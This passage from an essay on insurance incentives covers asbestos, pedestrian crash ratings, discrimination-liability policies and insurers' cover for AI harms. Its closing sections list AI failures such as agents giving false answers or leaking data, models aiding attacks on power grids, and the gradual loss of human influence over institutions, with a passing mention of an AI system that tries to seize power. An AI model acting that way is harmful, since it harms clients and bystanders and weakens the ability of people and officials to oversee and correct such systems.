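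According to Underwriters Laboratories' own history, its work and that of other fire prevention experts, including the insurers' National Board, helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos later proved deadly to people who inhaled it while mining it, manufacturing it or removing it from buildings. According to the same history, asbestos also saved many lives because builders used it so widely. The history gives no figures for either effect, so it is impossible to say which was larger. But the people who gained and the people who died were mostly different, and fire insurance covered damage to buildings, not lung disease among miners.

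The delay also mattered. Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after a person breathes in the fibres. American courts began to hold manufacturers liable to sick workers only in the 1970s, nearly 80 years after Merrill's first report, when most of the people who had sold or bought the early policies were dead.

Even an insurer that foresaw such a claim would have had a weak reason to prevent it. If its investments earn 5 per cent a year, an insurer can meet a $1 million claim due in 40 years by setting aside about $142,000 now. A $500,000 precaution might be worthwhile to the future victim, but it would cost the insurer far more than it saved. An insurer selling yearly policies may also doubt that it will still be responsible for the claim.

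Merrill could hardly have known about the danger, because doctors had barely begun to study asbestos disease in 1894. The case shows that fire insurers' engineers had no reason to look for it, not that they ignored it. Their method was sound within its limits, and they tested for exactly the harm their employers insured.

### Pedestrians

A car's insurer has no relationship with a pedestrian the car hits, so insurers are likely to give pedestrians less attention than car buyers.

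The dates fit this prediction. IIHS began rating how well cars protect their occupants in 1995. In 2013 it rated brakes that stop a car from hitting other vehicles, followed by headlights in 2016 and systems that prevent reversing crashes in 2018. It added ratings for pedestrian crash prevention in February 2019 (IIHS, *New ratings address pedestrian crashes*, 2019). By then American pedestrian deaths had been rising for most of a decade, from a low of 4,109 in 2009 (Streetsblog USA, *New Report Shows Pedestrian Fatalities Drop But Experts Say Not Enough*, 2025). They were 45 per cent higher by 2017 and peaked at 7,593 in 2022 (NHTSA, *Pedestrians*, 2026). Between 2009 and 2023, pedestrian deaths rose by 80 per cent while all other traffic deaths rose by 13 per cent (Governors Highway Safety Association, *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, 2025).

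The 2019 test uses mannequins in three scenarios: an adult steps into the road from the right, a child runs out from behind two parked vehicles, and an adult walks along the edge of the lane facing away from the car. Engineers score each car on how much it slows down. Nine of the first 11 small SUVs earned one of the two highest ratings, whereas only about one vehicle in ten earned a good rating when IIHS introduced its small overlap crash test. Roughly two-thirds of the automatic braking systems on 2019 models could already detect pedestrians, so the new rating reflected what manufacturers were already doing more than it pushed them to change.

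The late start also has an innocent explanation. IIHS could not rate pedestrian braking until cars had it, and it had already studied pedestrian safety. In 2011 it estimated that equipping every vehicle to detect pedestrians might prevent or make less severe up to 65 per cent of the most common single-vehicle pedestrian crashes. According to IIHS, its researchers had decades earlier been the first to document the danger to pedestrians of letting drivers turn right at a red light, and New York and other cities limited the practice as a result.

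Carmakers can also make cars less deadly to the people they hit. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) cites IIHS research showing that tall, blunt front ends raise a pedestrian's risk of death by 43.6 per cent compared with low, sloping ones. The IIHS pedestrian rating measures braking, so an SUV with a tall, blunt front can earn the top score if it brakes well.

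Policy limits may help explain why insurers rate cars' brakes before their fronts. Either a badly broken leg or a death can use up the $25,000 of coverage that many states require. An insurer that sold such a policy saves money when the car stops in time, but may save nothing when a softer front turns a death into a serious injury.

If every driver who killed a pedestrian in 2024 had carried that minimum, insurers would have owed at most $177 million for the 7,080 deaths. That is less than a fifth of 1 per cent of the deaths' economic cost, which Jackson and colleagues put at $94 billion. Many drivers carry more cover, and claims from the 71,635 people who survived with injuries would add to the total. But for deaths alone, the insurers' share looks small beside the $6 billion a year they once paid for minor damage to cars.

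The insurers' share falls further when the driver flees or the pedestrian may be partly at fault. Hit-and-run drivers killed nearly a quarter of the pedestrians who died in traffic in 2024, according to NHTSA, and unless the police find the driver there is no liability policy to claim on. In 27 per cent of the fatal crashes the pedestrian was over the legal alcohol limit for drivers, and 73 per cent of the deaths happened away from intersections. In such cases the driver's insurer can argue that the victim was partly to blame, which reduces the damages in most states and rules them out in a few.

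Liability insurance is the strongest evidence on the other side. Massachusetts made car owners buy it in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS. Because of those laws, car insurers pay when their customers injure strangers. HLDI, the insurers' data institute, tracks claims for injuries to other people as one of its six kinds of loss, and in 2018 it found that a Subaru braking system that detects pedestrians had cut the rate of likely pedestrian claims by 35 per cent. Insurers had the data for that figure, and a use for it, because they cover more than damage to their customers' own cars.

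Pedestrian deaths have since fallen. Jackson and colleagues project 6,732 for 2025, which would be the third yearly fall in a row but still 5 per cent above the 2019 figure. It is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to better brakes, because deaths jumped during the pandemic and may be returning to their earlier level.

### Discrimination claims

Since 1991 American insurers have sold employers a policy that pays when workers sue for discrimination, harassment or wrongful dismissal. Employers were paying about $1.6 billion a year for it by 2012. An insurer can reduce these claims by helping employers treat people fairly or win in court.

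Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer's customers commit 1,000 acts of discrimination in a year, and that 50 lead to claims costing $100,000 each, or $5 million. Training that prevented a tenth of the acts would spare 100 people and save the insurer $500,000. Advice on keeping better records of employees' failings might cut the average claim by a tenth, which would also save $500,000 but prevent no discrimination. If the training costs $400,000 and the advice $50,000, the insurer is $350,000 better off with the advice than with the training.

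Shauhin Talesh, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, concluded in *Legal Intermediaries* (2015) that insurers' written guidance was mostly about avoiding lawsuits, and much less about building a workplace free of discrimination. He attended four national conferences over two years, interviewed 29 people from the business there, read insurers' policies and manuals, and listened to their online training.

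One of his examples concerns performance improvement plans, which tell a struggling employee what to change and by when. Speakers at the conferences advised against giving one to an employee who had complained, because jurors tend to see the plan as a way to set someone up for dismissal. An employer that followed this advice might look better in court, but the employee would lose a warning and a chance to improve.

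In 2013, the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of a supervisor in harassment cases. Employers are more easily liable for what supervisors do, so after the decision speakers suggested having fewer supervisors and using the title sparingly. They also discouraged employers from sending many employees on training that might make them look like supervisors. When workplace bullying came up, one speaker told the audience not to worry because the policy had "a catch all for these situations".

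Insurers have also found ways to pay punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. About 25 states forbid insurance for such damages or for deliberate wrongs. Many policies therefore apply the law of whichever state is most favourable, and some large employers buy a second policy in Bermuda, where American insurance law does not apply. These workarounds could weaken Gabriel Weil's proposal to make AI developers pay punitive damages after a near miss. The developer would still be penalised if its insurer then raised its premium, but not if the insurer spread the cost over all its customers.

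Talesh acknowledges that he had no data on what employers did with the advice, or on whether insured employers discriminate more or less than others. Some services may well improve employers' conduct. The most popular is a telephone line that lets employers ask a lawyer, at no extra charge, questions such as whether they must offer training on sexual harassment. Insurers also check employers' handbooks against the law. An employer that learns the rules this way may break them less often, which would also save the insurer money.

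### Which AI harms come first

Most of the AI losses that insurers now cover fall on businesses, appear quickly and can be measured in money. According to Newsmax, the insurance broker Founder Shield arranges policies that cover professional firms when their AI malfunctions or invents facts and costs their clients money. For a higher premium, the policies can also cover losses from an AI agent that orders too much stock. Munich Re insures both companies that design AI models and companies that use them. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines, according to CSIS.

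Armilla, which tests AI models before it insures them, refuses to cover some uses. Newsmax reported in March 2026 that the company avoids anything related to medical diagnosis and applications focused on mental health. Errors in these uses can kill. Armilla's caution is understandable, since one death can lead to a very large claim, and it may be hard to prove whether the AI, the doctor or the illness caused the death. But when Armilla refuses to insure a diagnostic tool, it also doesn't test it.

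The refusal may protect some patients anyway. CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited". That is plausible for a hospital, which would hesitate to use a tool without cover, but much less so for a small company that sells a counselling app directly to people in distress, which may have few assets to lose and can trade without insurance. Refusal can also leave a risk unnoticed if a doctor uses the tool anyway and the mistake is covered by an older malpractice policy that doesn't mention AI.

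The largest possible harms are still mostly outside the insurance market. The table ranks AI harms by how much reason insurers currently have to test for them. The ranking is a judgement based on whether insurers cover the harm, how soon a claim would come and whether somebody could be held liable.

| Harm | Who bears it | Can they make a claim? | Insurers' position in late 2026 | Reason to test |
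|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent grants wrong refunds or gives a firm's clients false answers | Businesses and their clients | Usually, and soon | Specialists cover it | Strong |
| An AI agent leaks personal data | Consumers | Often, as a group | Specialists cover it | Strong |
| A chatbot defames a stranger | Bystanders | Yes, if they find out | Some general policies exclude it, a few new ones include it | Moderate |
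| An AI tool misses a disease or harms somebody in mental distress | Patients and consumers | Yes, but the cause is hard to prove | Armilla refuses it | Weak |
| One fault in a widely used model harms thousands of firms | Businesses, then their customers | Yes, all at once | Insurers fear it, and AIUC's experts advise excluding it for now | Weak |
| AI helps somebody to shut down a power grid or release a virus | Bystanders | In theory, for more than anyone could pay | Nobody sells cover on this scale | Weak |
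| People gradually lose influence over their institutions | Everybody | No | Nothing to insure | None |

A law such as Trout's narrow mandate could change which risks insurers put first, by giving them more reason to test for an attack on the power grid than for wrong refunds. Similarly, pedestrians matter to car insurers mainly because the law made drivers buy liability cover.

### Developers, businesses, consumers and bystanders

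Specialist insurers put businesses that use AI first, because these businesses pay most of the premiums and their mistakes soon lead to claims. The developers whose models they use are harder to insure. Developers' contracts also shift risk to business users and, according to CSIS, from them to consumers.

Many consumers' losses are too small to be worth claiming, which gives insurers less reason to prevent them. Suppose a travel company's AI agent gives 20,000 customers wrong advice about cancellations, and each loses $100, for a total of $2 million. If one customer in a hundred claims and wins, the insurer pays $20,000 plus some legal costs. A $50,000 test that would have caught the fault would save customers far more than it cost, but the insurer would probably lose money by paying for it. An Air Canada passenger did go to a tribunal over a chatbot's false promise, but few people would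 do that for $100.

But if a lawyer can sue on behalf of all 20,000, the insurer faces a $2 million claim, and preventing it is worth 40 times the cost of the test.

No contract limits what bystanders can recover, but they may struggle to find out whom to sue. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected the application, and a hospital hit by a cyber attack may never learn which AI model helped the attacker. When bystanders can identify the cause, their claims may be among the largest, because some involve injury or death.

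The number of American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to figures from the AI insurer Testudo that CSIS quotes. Testudo sells cover against such lawsuits, and the number started from a low base, but more claims give insurers more reason both to care about the people who bring them and to hire good lawyers. One complaint that Trout lists from sceptics of regulation by insurance is that insurers sometimes encourage customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

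AI gives insurers many chances to put their own risks first. An insurer could advise a customer to keep fewer records of what its AI agent does, because the records would help anyone suing the customer. Cyber insurers set a precedent by accepting that investigators often write no report on a breach. Keeping fewer records would also make the agent harder to test. Specialist insurers have a reason to resist this because they need the records to price their policies, and AIUC's standard requires companies to keep them.

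### Harm with no claimant

Some harms would give nobody a legal claim, even if the courts worked well. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could slowly lose influence over governments, companies and culture as AI takes over their work. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and workers. If AI supplied most of the labour, they would need people less, even without a sudden accident or an AI system that tried to seize power.

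An insurer has no reason to fund testing for a harm that no policy covers, because the insurer would face no claims. The harm might also take decades to appear, and no court could say who caused it.

Changes in liability law could make insurers take account of some related harms. Liability without fault, which Trout favours, would help a bystander who can show that an AI system caused an injury but not that its developer was negligent. Compulsory insurance would ensure there was money to pay claims. Longer deadlines for suing would help with harms that take years to appear, as asbestos disease did, but would make the insurance harder to price.

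Liability without fault also gives firms a reason to do less of a dangerous activity, which is more relevant to a gradual loss of human influence. Trout distinguishes between how much of an activity a firm does, such as the miles its drivers cover, and how carefully it does each part. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only for carelessness, but a firm that must pay for every injury it causes can also reduce its costs by doing less. People would lose influence mostly through the number of separate decisions to replace a person with a machine, each of them careful and sensible by itself. But firms would still be liable only for injuries, and most of those decisions would cause none that a court could recognise.

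Lawmakers could create a claimant for losses that currently have none. After an oil spill, American law lets public bodies recover the cost of restoring wildlife and habitats, though no private person owns them. A legislature might do the same for specific losses of human control. Suppose a city buys an AI system to decide who receives housing benefit, and after five years no official understands the rules well enough to correct the system. If the supplier had promised that officials could take over, the law could let a regulator charge it for training staff and rebuilding the records. The supplier's insurer would then have a reason to check, before the sale and every year afterwards, that officials could take over.

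This would work only where somebody can identify an institution, a supplier and a cost. It could not address the whole process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which would consist of millions of lawful choices by businesses, governments and voters, many of whom would welcome the results at the time. A court could not divide the blame among them or put a price on a citizen's lost influence over a government. Insurers also will not cover the expected results of their customers' deliberate choices. If the process went far enough, people would lose influence over courts and legislatures too.

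Insurers are making some of the same choices themselves. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin that sets expectations for governance, testing and bias checks when insurers use AI, according to CSIS. An insurer that lets AI settle claims saves money just as its customers do when they replace staff with AI, and it has no reason to record the change as a loss.
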